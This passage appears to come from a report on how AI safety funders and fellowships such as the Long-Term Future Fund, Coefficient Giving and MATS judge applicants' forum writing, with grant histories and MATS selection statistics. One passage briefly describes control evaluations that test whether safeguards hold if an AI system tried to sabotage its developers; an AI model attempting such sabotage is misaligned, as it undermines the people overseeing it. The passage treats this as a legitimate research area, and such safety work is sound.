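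Another participant offered a simpler explanation, that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on the forums. This person also believed that the people at private research retreats, or those one met when visiting MIRI or FHI, were better on average than those who posted on LessWrong. Prejudice against forum authors seemed an unlikely cause, since Habryka could be expected to favor them. The original commenter had guessed that only 10 to 20 people were serious about alignment but neither paid for it nor active on the forums, and asked whether the true number was much higher. The commenter also pointed out that the private discussions were hard to join without invitations or money for travel.

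Habryka's answer is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because the fund did not publish who had applied. If forum authors rarely applied, their absence from the list of grants is weak evidence of how the managers treated posts.

The next set of grants, in November 2019, fits his account. Wentworth received $30,000 to develop a mathematical theory of abstraction. He had been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, where several leading researchers had seriously discussed and praised them, and Habryka called this "one of the main reasons for this grant". This is the strongest statement in the fund's explanations that forum writing earned someone a grant. Habryka was impressed by who had replied and what they had written, and he did not mention karma. Wentworth had also attended a MIRI summer programme and had strong testimonials from alignment researchers, so he had much of what the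 unsuccessful author lacked.

Hubinger, who was also on the commenter's list, later became a manager of the fund. He recommended Wentworth's grant in the December 2021 report.

### Shorter explanations

The detailed grant explanations of April 2019 took a lot of effort to produce. Many readers praised them, but some attacked individual grants, and one commenter warned that having to defend every explanation against unfair or rude criticism would discourage the managers from writing more. By November the managers were short of time, and Habryka published brief explanations of 15 grants. Ten cite favourable opinions from people who knew the applicant or had used the applicant's services. Two cite the online writing of the applicants themselves, Wentworth and Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Van Nostrand, who received $19,000 to study how people become competent in unfamiliar fields, had written online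 for years about effective altruism and rationality, and had also done good independent research for clients.

When the fund's managers answered questions on the EA Forum in December 2020, they disagreed about independent research (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). This is the kind of work for which applicants most often have only posts to show. Adam Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. He said LessWrong and the Alignment Forum gave independent researchers some support, but working outside an organisation still seemed much worse. Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic, because good people often failed to get the few jobs available. Gleave did see a use for grants to people who were promising but risky to hire, because independent work would give them a more substantial portfolio to show employers.

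When a reader asked what the fund's managers would do with $1 billion, one said he would spend perhaps $100 million over ten years on expanding LessWrong and the EA Forum and paying researchers who worked mainly there. He would combine this with a new system of peer evaluation to hold them accountable. He evidently thought the forums' existing votes and comments were not enough to judge researchers by.

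By late 2021 the fund was making more grants than its managers had time to explain. Bergal and colleagues expected most grants in future reports to get one sentence, with more for large or especially interesting ones. Their report appeared more than eight months after the grant decisions, and one reader complained about the delay. The head of EA Funds replied that writing reports took time away from making grants, and that openness was less necessary now that much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. Grantees could also now opt out of publication, and the managers showed each of them the text before publishing it, so an unflattering remark about an applicant's writing was less likely to appear.

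As planned, the fund's managers explained 15 grants at some length for the period from January 2022 to April 2023 and gave well over 200 others a single line each. At least five of the longer explanations cite the applicant's public writing, which suggests that forum writing still mattered in 2021 but that the short format had hidden it. However, the managers chose which grants to explain, so five in 15 is not an estimate for all the grants.

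Two of the five show how Habryka used posts when he could not judge the research, or disagreed with it. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 to continue highly technical alignment research that he had engaged with relatively little. He relied mainly on references, but her contributions to other online conversations had also convinced him that she understood the alignment problem deeply. Turner, by then an established researcher, received $220,000 for a year's work. Habryka still had doubts about Turner's choice of direction, but thought the work was of high quality and often found his contributions to online discussions interesting and useful.

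A post could also fill gaps in an application. Four researchers asked for $167,480 to extend a method for detecting whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, found their application rather unspecific and turned to their LessWrong post for concrete ideas. He thought the two best were reasonable but not amazing. The four had no established research record, but strong references from Wentworth and the method's inventor made Larsen much more excited about the team.

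In the other two cases, the writing supported a record that was already strong. Parikh liked Jeffrey Ladish's public writing on AI risk. Ladish was starting an organisation and had worked on information security at Anthropic. Parikh also noted that Robert Long, who was organising a workshop on AI consciousness, had blogged a good deal about the subject. Long also had a doctorate in philosophy from New York University.

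When Bergal stepped down as chair in 2023, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund currently worked. A one-line entry in the fund's reports gives a name, a sum and a purpose, but not whether a manager read the applicant's posts. The reports also leave out rejected applicants, so they don't show whether a post ever led the fund to reject someone.

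### After the fund's closure

In announcing the closure, Parikh argued that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and that a new team should not inherit its name and reputation. The Long-Term Future Fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and other projects within its scope, partly through Habryka's platform Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million for its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Applicants who had agreed to share their applications did not need to apply separately to Lightcone Commons.

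The change of managers may matter more to forum authors than any change in the rules, because the most detailed praise for forum writing came from Habryka. The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grant programme at another foundation and worked in venture capital. EA Funds describes the new fund's scope and grant sizes on its public page but doesn't mention writing samples or forum posts. Some of the old managers planned to continue part-time at Lightcone Commons or the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund favours applicants with a record of valuable work but accepts other signs of promise from newcomers.

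At the launch, EA Funds promised quarterly reports with representative explanations of what the new fund supported and why, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds will still choose which grants to explain, and it will include private grants only in the totals.

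## What Coefficient Giving and other funders ask for

Coefficient Giving does not list forum posts or writing samples among the materials it requires from individuals. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, it required a record of clear writing for one kind of work, conceptual research on AI risk, and warned that it would set a high bar for that work. It has published much less than the LTFF did about why it funded particular people, so outsiders mostly have to infer how a post affects its decisions.

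### What applicants send

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which was open in mid-2026, takes applications for money to support a degree, an unpaid internship or a few months of independent study. Research projects have had separate calls. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covered technical safety research and closed in April 2025, before the organisation became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed on 25 January 2026. Both calls began with an expression of interest, a short pitch that staff used to decide who should submit more.

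| Programme | First stage | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Career development and transition | Proposal and personal statement of up to 250 words each, budget, CV of up to two pages, academic transcript, "a few other questions" | Sometimes further information or a brief video interview |
| Technical AI safety | Expression of interest of 300 words | Research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget, then a short video call (longer discussions for large grants) |
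| AI governance | Expression of interest, meant to take an hour at most | Full proposal taking two to six hours, then discussion with a grantmaker |

No writing sample, portfolio or letter of reference appears in these lists, though the "few other questions" could include a request for links. Apart from those questions, an applicant for career funding has two statements, totaling at most 500 words, to make a case. A forum post can enter the application as a line on the CV or a link in the proposal. A 3,000-word post is six times as long as both statements combined, so it can only help much if an evaluator opens it.

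The person evaluating an application may not work for the funder. Coefficient Giving sometimes sends applications to outside advisers, and in May 2026 it began several weeks of joint evaluation with BlueDot Impact, which runs its own career transition grants. Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions. An adviser might recognise an applicant's name from the forums, or might never have visited them.

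Coefficient Giving's criteria for career funding don't mention public writing, but it could help an applicant meet some of them. The funder is particularly interested in people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about global catastrophic risk or the long-term future, and who are able to contribute. It also wants evidence that they have thought critically, and in reasonable detail, about how their plans would reduce risk. Two years of posts on a subject would be good evidence of engagement. But good writing would not satisfy another criterion, that the money must make a difference. An applicant who already has equivalent support may be turned down, however promising they are.

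Coefficient Giving also describes nine kinds of applicant it would consider. They include a final-year undergraduate who wants a doctorate in machine learning, a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to explore safety careers, and a recent physics PhD who plans to teach themselves interpretability. The applicants have degrees, jobs and plans but no published writing, like those in the sample grants the LTFF's managers invented.

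### Where a writing record was required

In the technical call, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas and encouraged applications even from people who had "barely thought about" them. Open Philanthropy's accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), set out what a proposal in each area needed.

For much of the experimental work, those requirements concerned the project. Control evaluations, for example, test whether safeguards would hold if an AI system tried to sabotage its developers. A proposal for one needed a set of realistic tasks on which a malicious model could do harm, a "blue team" to build the safeguards and a "red team" to attack them. The criteria did not include the researcher's publications.

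For conceptual work, by contrast, Open Philanthropy wanted people to publish their views on how AI would develop, the main risks and what research might reduce them. It required applicants to have "a track record of clear writing on complex topics" and to have engaged deeply with existing arguments, or be willing to. First-hand experience of the research they discussed was a bonus. The guide doesn't specify where the earlier writing had to appear, but its examples of relevant work include Redwood Research's blog and pieces by Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, all three of whom appear in the LTFF's history as people who wrote about alignment online. A strong series of forum posts would very probably have met the writing requirement.

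This was one of the areas that Open Philanthropy advised applicants to avoid if they had another option. It was especially doubtful about foundational research into agency, which it placed in the same area and said had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It also warned that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones, both for agency research and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI. For both, it asked for a strong record of progress in difficult fields.

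It makes sense to ask for more evidence about a person when their proposal is hard to judge. Habryka similarly relied on references and online discussions to assess Kosoy, whose mathematics he had not studied closely. In the technical call, a writing record therefore mattered most for the work that Open Philanthropy was least eager to fund. An engineer proposing a control evaluation was better off designing a good experiment than writing another essay.

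Open Philanthropy could also pay for some writing after choosing an applicant. For new approaches to superintelligence, it expected to consider planning grants of three or six months, during which the recipient would develop the proposal in writing, consult advisers and look for partners.

### Governance research and independent writers

At the first stage of the governance call, Coefficient Giving mainly assessed how the project would reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, and their strategic judgement. Its criteria for judgement included "reasoning transparency", the habit of explaining what a conclusion is based on and how confident one is in it. A forum post can show this much better than a CV.

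Other preferences put applicants whose only record was forum writing at a disadvantage. Coefficient Giving generally wanted research projects to be based at an established institution, such as a think tank or university laboratory, or to work closely with one. It was open to independent researchers, and to people with no research record if their project was unusually promising and well defined. It suggested that people with no research record name experienced advisers, which is hard for a writer who knows nobody in the field.

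Grant size was another obstacle. Coefficient Giving usually preferred a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year and thought smaller projects should ideally go to other funders. It directed individuals who wanted to study or explore a new career to its career development programme, whose application gave them 500 words.

Reading the forums may have helped these applicants more than posting on them, because they could become familiar with the outlook behind Coefficient Giving's AI grants without publishing anything. Coefficient Giving said this familiarity would probably improve their chances, although it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

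### What the grant descriptions leave open

There is little public record of how these funders choose individuals. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* (2021) combines a round of scholarships into one entry of $1,766,373, and the 2022 entry of the same name does the same for $4,830,145. Each sum was to be spent over two years. The totals show that support for individuals nearly tripled between the two rounds, but not why grantmakers chose one person over another. By contrast, in 2019 the LTFF published several paragraphs on single grants of $20,000.

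By mid-2026, Coefficient Giving had added profiles of four people who received career funding:

- Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who had taken a BlueDot course. Her grant paid for a master's degree in machine learning, and she later joined the UK AI Security Institute.
- Bryce Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a biology software company. He planned to try several kinds of safety research but took an internship at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which then hired him.
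- Robi Rahman was moving from chemical engineering into AI safety and finishing a master's in data science at Harvard. After four months of part-time study and internships, he went on to the research group Epoch AI and then MIRI.
- Cecil Abungu, who had specialised in constitutional law, received one grant to move into AI governance and another for a doctorate at Cambridge.

None of the profiles mentions a forum post. They suggest that Coefficient Giving funds people with ordinary professional and academic backgrounds, but they are weaker evidence that it ignores writing, because their purpose is to show what the grants achieved. All four people are successes, and the profiles don't explain why they were chosen. The profiles also don't show whether any of the four linked to a post or whether anyone read it.

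### Grantmakers who go looking

An applicant's materials matter less when the grantmaker makes the first approach. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That is almost four times what the team had planned to spend on its technical call, so either the call grew a great deal or the team granted much of the money in other ways. MATS invites fellows to work with the team as junior grantmakers. Besides processing proposals, they may interview experts, help set up new organisations and try to interest potential grantees in neglected work.

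The governance team is moving in the same direction. After its call closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving shifted staff towards finding important gaps and ways to fill them. By September it was also inviting people to found ambitious safety initiatives through its *Project Tailwind*.

A grantmaker looking for someone to fill one of these gaps could find them through a forum post, a paper, a colleague's recommendation or a fellowship. Coefficient Giving has not published figures on how it found the people it approached. MATS notes that two of the programme officers on the technical team used to be researchers. They should therefore be able to assess a technical post without relying on its karma.

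### Funds with closer ties to the forums

The ARM Fund uses the same scoring procedure as the LTFF, with a threshold likely to be between 2.5 and 3, so it also gives no separate points for writing. But its managers try to avoid funding people who might "create a hostile environment for intellectual inquiry", so years of abusive forum comments would be relevant even if the applicant's research were good.

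The fund also says that its team, while working for the LTFF, was the first to support Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety. It says other funders at the time doubted the value of public technical communication outside academic papers and "dense blog posts". This is the fund's own account of its rivals, but it suggests that detailed posts were already respected as technical work when videos were not.

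Lightcone Infrastructure has also built software that others have used to distribute more than $100 million, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funders and their advisers enter numbers reflecting their opinions of each project, and the software combines these into the fund's published recommendations. Readers cannot tell from the recommended amount whether any funder or adviser had read the applicant's posts.

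For an earlier programme, described in *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Lightcone chose about five evaluators, partly for their general reasoning ability and partly because their networks included applicants and referees. Lightcone therefore intended personal acquaintance to be a source of evidence. The application was supposed to take one or two hours, and Lightcone offered sessions where people could fill it in together and ask questions.

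Lightcone's current platform, Lightcone Commons, asks for even less and does not require a writing sample. Its *Apply for funding* lists four required sections, which cover what applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. Applicants can structure the first three answers as they like and edit them after submission, so they could add a link to a post they finished later.

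Lightcone Commons, run by Habryka's team, tells donors that there are very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant, that even fewer are hard to game, and that information about applicants is scattered across the internet. It therefore pays evaluators with good reputations to look for that information, and draws some of them from the network the team built while running LessWrong. Evaluators from that network are more likely than most to have read an applicant's posts already.

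Evaluators' pay may limit how much more they read. They receive 2% of the money donors allocate to them, or $10,000 on $500,000 of grants, no matter how many hours they spend. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute roughly $20 million in its first round, so all the evaluators together would earn about $400,000. Donors can see records of the evaluators' arguments. If applicants and researchers could read them too, these records would be the best available evidence of how evaluators use forum writing.

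### Prizes and essay contests

In a prize contest, the organiser pays for finished writing that judges have assessed, instead of for a plan. Entrants don't need to want a job or have a credible project for the next six months. Someone has also agreed to read their entries, which forum authors can't count on.

Judges can apply more specific standards than forum voters do. Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes were for essays on possible new areas of philanthropy, not specifically AI safety. Open Philanthropy told entrants to write for its chief executive and to imagine a clever reader who knew the basics but otherwise depended on their work to understand the subject. Among other things, it looked for transparent reasoning, attention to uncertainty, and rough numerical estimates of how important, neglected and tractable a problem was. It was also interested in what a grantmaker could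 do about the problem. An essay could meet these standards and still get little karma, because most forum readers don't make grants.

Unsuccessful entrants do much of the work in an essay contest without pay. Suppose 100 people each spend 30 hours on an essay and ten of them win $5,000 each. The organiser gets 3,000 hours of work for $50,000, or about $17 an hour, and 90 people are paid nothing. Those 90 can still publish their essays on a forum, which makes a contest less wasteful than a long application form that only a funder sees.

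For a funder looking for researchers, winning an essay contest is stronger evidence than a high karma score if the judges are experts who read the essays closely. But it is evidence about only one essay, usually on a question somebody else chose. A decision to fund or hire the winner would also depend on what they wanted to do next and whether they could do it.

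## How MATS and other fellowships select applicants

MATS mentors used to choose fellows by setting difficult questions and reading the answers. By summer 2026, a language model was grading applicants before mentors saw them. Applicants still write a good deal, but most of this writing is private and answers questions set by MATS or its mentors. MATS's selection data are unusually detailed, but a search found no figure in them for forum posts, so the effect of posting has to be inferred from the qualities that MATS did measure.

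### From mentors' questions to central scoring

Applicants for MATS's Winter 2022 cohort sent a CV and written answers to questions from each mentor they wanted to work with. MATS judged them on those answers and their earlier research. It warned that some questions were hard, and that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. The mentors included Alex Turner, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who all wrote about alignment online, so they might well have recognised an applicant's posts.

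MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, each stream still reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, and MATS added a partial central review for cohort 9.0. The central reviewers rated research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. A forum post could have counted towards the publication record, but a search found no definition of "publication record".

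Cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, was the first to depend on central scoring. It had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and chose research tracks such as empirical research or policy. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It also advised each stream on which applicants to consider.
2. A language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against written criteria. For the empirical track, which was the most popular, MATS combined the grades into a composite score and advanced the people with the highest scores.
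3. Applicants applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted.

| Step in summer 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Applied to MATS | 2,203 |
| Applied to particular streams (last stage) | 1,059 |
| Appeared in at least one stream's ranking | 189 |
| Received an offer | about 120 |
| Accepted an offer | 108 |

According to MATS's summaries, about 600 people reached the last stage, but MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports 1,059. The smaller number probably covers only the empirical applicants who advanced on their composite score. The 1,059 consisted of 791 empirical applicants, up to 147 of whom had arrived by other routes, and applicants from other tracks.

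Even at this stage, mentors had little time for each person. Data on 46 streams show 9,143 applications, or about 200 per stream.

The language model's advice did not shorten the list much. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants the model recommended to them and 0.7% of those it advised them to reject. MATS calls the rejections highly accurate, but almost any rejection would have looked accurate because streams ranked fewer than 3% of all the applicants they saw.

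These figures come from a set of 31 unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026. The analyses draw on MATS's internal application records and mention a labelling step on the "Sanyu-side". Sanyu Rajakumar, a programme manager, runs the application process, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*. The analyses are therefore almost certainly MATS's own work, and Rajakumar or a close colleague probably produced them. Notes on method refer to CLAUDE.md, a file that normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI system may have done some of the writing. That could explain why the written summaries sometimes disagree with the tables beside them, in which case the tables are more reliable.

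### How the composite score works

MATS calculated an empirical applicant's composite as

composite = 0.50 × *R* × *m* + 0.35 × *T* + 0.15 × *S*

where *R* is research skills, *T* technical execution and *S* soft skills. Technical execution is itself an average, made up of 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The multiplier *m* reflects how relevant the applicant's research experience is to the streams they chose. It is 1.00 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience, and it affects only the research score. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the composite runs from 0 to 4.

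On that same scale, a hypothetical strong writer scores 2 for machine-learning engineering, 2 for software engineering and 3 for mathematics, which gives 2.2 for technical execution. A hypothetical strong engineer scores 4, 4 and 3, which gives 3.8.

| Applicant | Research | Technical | Soft | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer, directly relevant research | 4 | 2.2 | 4 | 3.37 |
| Engineer, directly relevant research | 3 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.28 |
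| Writer, adjacent research | 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 | 2.2 | 4 | 3.07 |
| Writer, distant research | 4 × 0.60 = 2.4 | 2.2 | 4 | 2.57 |

The writer ranks slightly ahead if the research is directly relevant and clearly behind if it is only adjacent. So someone who has posted for years about one part of alignment might lose most of the benefit by applying to streams that focus on another.

A search found no published rule for how forum posts enter the research score, so their effect on the composite could depend on how the grader treated them. If a good series of posts persuaded the grader to raise the score for directly relevant research from 3 to 4, the composite would rise by 0.50, as much as it would from 1.43 more points for technical execution. If the grader instead treated the posts as a sign of good communication and added one point for soft skills, the composite would rise by only 0.15. The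 grader might also have given the posts no credit.

MATS chose the weights by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* used a statistical model to estimate which weights would best have matched the streams' rankings of 480 last-stage applicants. The estimated weights were 0.57 for research skills, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering, 0.05 for soft skills and 0 for machine-learning engineering. With those weights, the writer with directly relevant research would outscore the engineer by 3.47 to 3.15, and the writer with adjacent research would almost tie with the engineer. But the new weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and weighting all five scores equally did as well as the original formula. An applicant can therefore learn little from the exact percentages.

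The composite score mattered most as a barrier to low-scoring applicants. Among empirical applicants, streams ranked 28.7% of those in the top fifth by composite score and 0.9% of those in the bottom fifth. Of the 147 empirical applicants who were ranked, 22 came from the bottom 60%, so MATS's summary slightly overstates the case in saying that this group had essentially no chance.

Some applicants reached the last stage without a high enough composite score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 14 people who advanced because they scored in the top 10% on CodeSignal, a standard coding test. Streams ranked five of them. Another 133 people advanced because streams recommended them, and streams ranked 22 of that group. A search found no similar pathway for excellent writers, although posts could have influenced some of the recommendations if they were in the application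 materials.

Selection criteria also varied by stream. MATS found that interpretability streams gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams gave more to software engineering and soft skills. In streams that evaluate what AI models can do, applicants with higher soft-skills scores had slightly worse chances. The share of applicants ranked also varied, from 5 of about 400 in Lee Sharkey's stream to 13 of about 60 in that of Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents. A writer whose posts are mainly theoretical might do better in Demski's stream than in a popular experimental one, though Demski's applicants may have suited his stream unusually well.

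### Which measures matched the streams' choices

MATS tested several other measures against the same outcome: whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. The measures closest to forum writing cover involvement in AI safety, views about AI risk, policy applicants' research and communication skills, and performance on reasoning and writing tests.

| Measure | Applicants | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
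|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of AI safety engagement | 2,203 | 0.525 | 0.501–0.547 |
| Years of AI safety engagement | 1,235 | 0.597 | 0.549–0.646 |
| Risk-ranking question | 2,199 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.688 |
| Research-taste test (empirical track) | 393 | 0.634 | 0.570–0.694 |
| Research skills (policy applicants) | 423 | 0.790 | 0.730–0.845 |
| Analytical communication (policy applicants) | 423 | 0.664 | 0.573–0.742 |
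| Writing test (policy applicants) | 82 | 0.533 | 0.378–0.685 |

The engagement count comes from a question on which applicants ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. It predicted barely better than guessing. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* points out that the count does not distinguish applicants with one serious programme from applicants with three superficial ones. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the count to the composite did not improve its predictions either. A count of forum posts would probably have the same weakness, because it would treat a short reaction the same as an original argument.

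MATS suggested replacing the list with a question about what applicants had built, published or contributed. Forum authors would then have an obvious place to describe their posts, and graders would have something to read. The answers could also be used to test whether such contributions matter, which is not possible with the present data.

The risk-ranking question was more predictive. Applicants ordered a set of AI risks, and MATS scored them from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched a reference ordering. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants whose scores were in the bottom fifth and 15.1% of those whose scores were in the top fifth. MATS says the question added little once applicants had reached the last stage, but the AUC there was still 0.612, slightly lower than in the whole pool. An applicant could learn the reference ordering by reading the forums without posting. The score might also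 reflect general familiarity with the field, or agreement with the people who wrote the question.

The research-taste test measured something a careful forum post is also supposed to show. Applicants assessed a hypothetical research problem, and one applicant in a later round had to suggest explanations and decide which to investigate first. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The scores barely correlated with the composite, so the test seems to measure a separate ability. Adding it to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, though the confidence interval for the increase just included zero. Mentors may find such a test easier to use than posts because every applicant faces the same problem.

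One would expect good writing to help most in policy. *Applying to MATS* (2026), the call for that summer's applicants, asked for policy professionals with "strong writing ability". For policy applicants, MATS also replaced the technical score with one for analytical communication. The communication score predicted the streams' choices, but clearly less well than the research score did (AUC 0.664 versus 0.790), although MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes the two as about equally informative.

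With only 82 applicants, the result for the writing test is too uncertain to show much. The confidence interval is wide enough that streams may have slightly preferred people with worse scores, or the test may have been more useful than the communication score. A low score for research skills was a much clearer obstacle, since streams ranked none of the 91 policy applicants who scored 2 or lower. MATS takes this to mean that the writing test didn't help any of them get ranked, but doesn't say how many of them took it.

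MATS's *Summer 2026* lists writing samples among the further evaluations that some applicants might face. "Writing sample" may mean a set task here, since MATS uses the same phrase for the policy writing test in its analysis, but applicants could read it as an invitation to submit an existing text such as a forum post.

### References from safety organisations

MATS let each applicant name two referees and sorted the referees by type. Applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were much more likely to be ranked. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of these 250 applicants and 7.2% of the others. The difference was smaller for academic referees in AI or machine learning, with 11.3% of applicants ranked with one and 7.1% without.

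MATS's summary also says that referees from government and industry counted against applicants. The table shows this only for referees from industries other than AI, with rates of 4.4% for applicants who had one and 9.2% for those who didn't. Applicants with a government or policy referee did better than the rest (12.2% versus 8.3%).

Part of the gap for safety organisations arises because the comparison group includes 412 people with no classified reference, many of whom had probably dropped out or failed before MATS collected references. Without them, the figure rises from 7.2% to 8.9%, still less than half of 19.6%. Among empirical applicants at the last stage, the presence of a safety referee had an AUC of 0.568, so it was far from decisive. A referee in the field may also indicate relevant experience that mentors would have noticed anyway. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*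 reports that fellows in cohort 9.0 with such referees later received slightly higher ratings from their mentors.

Forum posts could help an applicant indirectly by leading to a reference. MATS recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as places to share ideas and get feedback, and a researcher who gives feedback on a post might later work with its author and become a referee. MATS's data would then include the reference but not the post. Nobody has published how applicants met their referees, so it's unclear how often this happens. An applicant who finds a referee who works in AI safety through a job or a course gets the same advantage without posting.

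### What applicants write, and two who described it

For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS asked for two long answers of about 200 to 600 words each, one to three further answers for some tracks, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. Applicants who advanced answered questions from individual streams, some of which asked for a longer research proposal. Empirical applicants first took one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill. The published description does not mention links to posts, though applicants could include them when describing their background. Applicants also can't freely reuse a published essay as an answer, since the answer has to fit the question. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants may not have a language model write any part of the application unless a particular form or test allows it.

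Two applicants have published detailed accounts, and they disagree about how much these answers matter. The first applied to cohort 6.0 in summer 2024, which had 40 mentors, and answered the questions of 13 of them. Three of those 13 offered interviews, as did nine other mentors. Five mentors made offers, including one whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer.

The applicant concluded that written answers mattered less than expected, and that relevant machine-learning research mattered much more. Mentors asked mostly about the applicant's past work on a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from language models and on evaluations of AI autonomy at the nonprofit METR. They showed little interest in conceptual work such as a survey paper on AI deception. In interviews, the applicant mostly suggested research ideas and made them more concrete under questioning. MATS had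 rejected the applicant in earlier rounds, and the applicant now attributed this to a lack of exciting safety research rather than too few applications.

The second applicant joined the OpenAI safety team's stream in cohort 11.0, in autumn 2026, with no AI safety or machine-learning work on their CV. But they had written or co-written three papers in mathematics and automated planning, one with a well-known mathematician, and were interning at a large software company. They did badly on the coding test, scoring 435 out of 600.

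One applicant spent 20 to 25 hours answering 14 questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words. Eight streams turned them down. During the OpenAI interview, they got the impression that their essay was the main reason the team had invited them. The essay set out a detailed research proposal, including which models they would use, what evaluations they would run and how different early results would change the plan. The interview included a presentation on a paper they had received the day before. The applicant advised others to avoid fashionable topics and obvious extensions of existing papers.

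The two accounts can be reconciled. One applicant had well-known safety projects that mentors could discuss, while the other had none and needed the essay to show that they could think about safety research. If that is right, writing matters most for newcomers. But two successful applicants from different cohorts are a very small sample, and neither saw the mentors' deliberations. The second applicant's eight rejections also suggest that a good essay for one stream may not help with another.

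Neither applicant mentions a forum post. The essay that seems to have helped the second applicant was a private answer to a particular team's question, and it described experiments in far more detail than most forum posts do. Posting could still be good practice for writing such an essay, and a post on a promising experiment might become the basis of a proposal.

### The 2025 argument over karma and execution

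In 2025, a researcher who had taken part in cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 argued that MATS gave too much weight to academic credentials, coding and machine-learning experience. Habryka had said that about half of fellows could not explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might threaten human survival. The researcher partly agreed, but said most fellows they knew did worry about the danger. The researcher suggested that MATS also look for "something like LessWrong karma but harder to Goodhart", meaning harder to raise without improving what it is supposed to measure.

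The researcher did not propose using karma itself or explain how the better version would work. They also suggested testing applicants, without internet access or AI help, on basic questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. Applicants would find it harder to prepare for such a test by collecting upvotes, but one critic replied that they could easily learn the expected answers to those particular questions.

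That critic mainly objected that the field now lacked people who could carry out research. The critic argued that most senior researchers had more good ideas than they could pursue, and that alignment experiments increasingly required complicated training setups and infrastructure. On this view, a forum author who explains the arguments about AI risk well but cannot run experiments has little to offer most mentors. The critic also thought people could do valuable work, such as building research tools, without being especially worried about human extinction.

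Others disputed both parts of the argument. One pointed out that senior researchers had always had more ideas than time, so the surplus did not show that conceptual understanding had become less valuable. People who understood the field well might choose better projects. Another thought the field had few ideas that were likely to solve alignment. A third suggested that the early cohorts, which had selected for engagement with an unusual subject, might have been slightly weaker on average but produced more exceptional researchers, though they admitted this was mostly armchair reasoning.

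A representative of MATS rejected the estimate that half of fellows could not explain the risk. The representative agreed that mentors increasingly cared more about running research, usually in machine learning, than about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and thought this was good. But they expected that mentors might value strategic knowledge more as AI took over some of the experimental work.

In the summer 2026 rankings, research skills scores best predicted the streams' choices, and machine-learning engineering scores added nothing once the other scores were known. This does not fit the simplest version of the claim that execution is what is scarce. However, everyone in that comparison had already reached the last stage, usually with a composite score that included engineering. The research score may also have rewarded people for running experiments, so the result is little evidence about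 purely conceptual writing.

Mentors can make their own selections. One said they had recently selected people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking, without much pressure to produce visible results. The same mentor warned that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily assess, even when a mentor would prefer them to think. An applicant with no technical background had found it very hard to identify mentors who wanted that kind of fellow.

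### Neel Nanda's separate process

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks people to do research as part of their application to his MATS stream. His August 2025 call for applications asked them to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, investigating an interpretability problem of their choice. They also had to send him a write-up with an executive summary, for which he allowed up to two extra hours. He planned to invite about 32 applicants to a paid five-week online programme ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He would then choose about eight for the main fellowship, largely on their performance in the sprint. He used the same exploration phase for summer 2026, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms.

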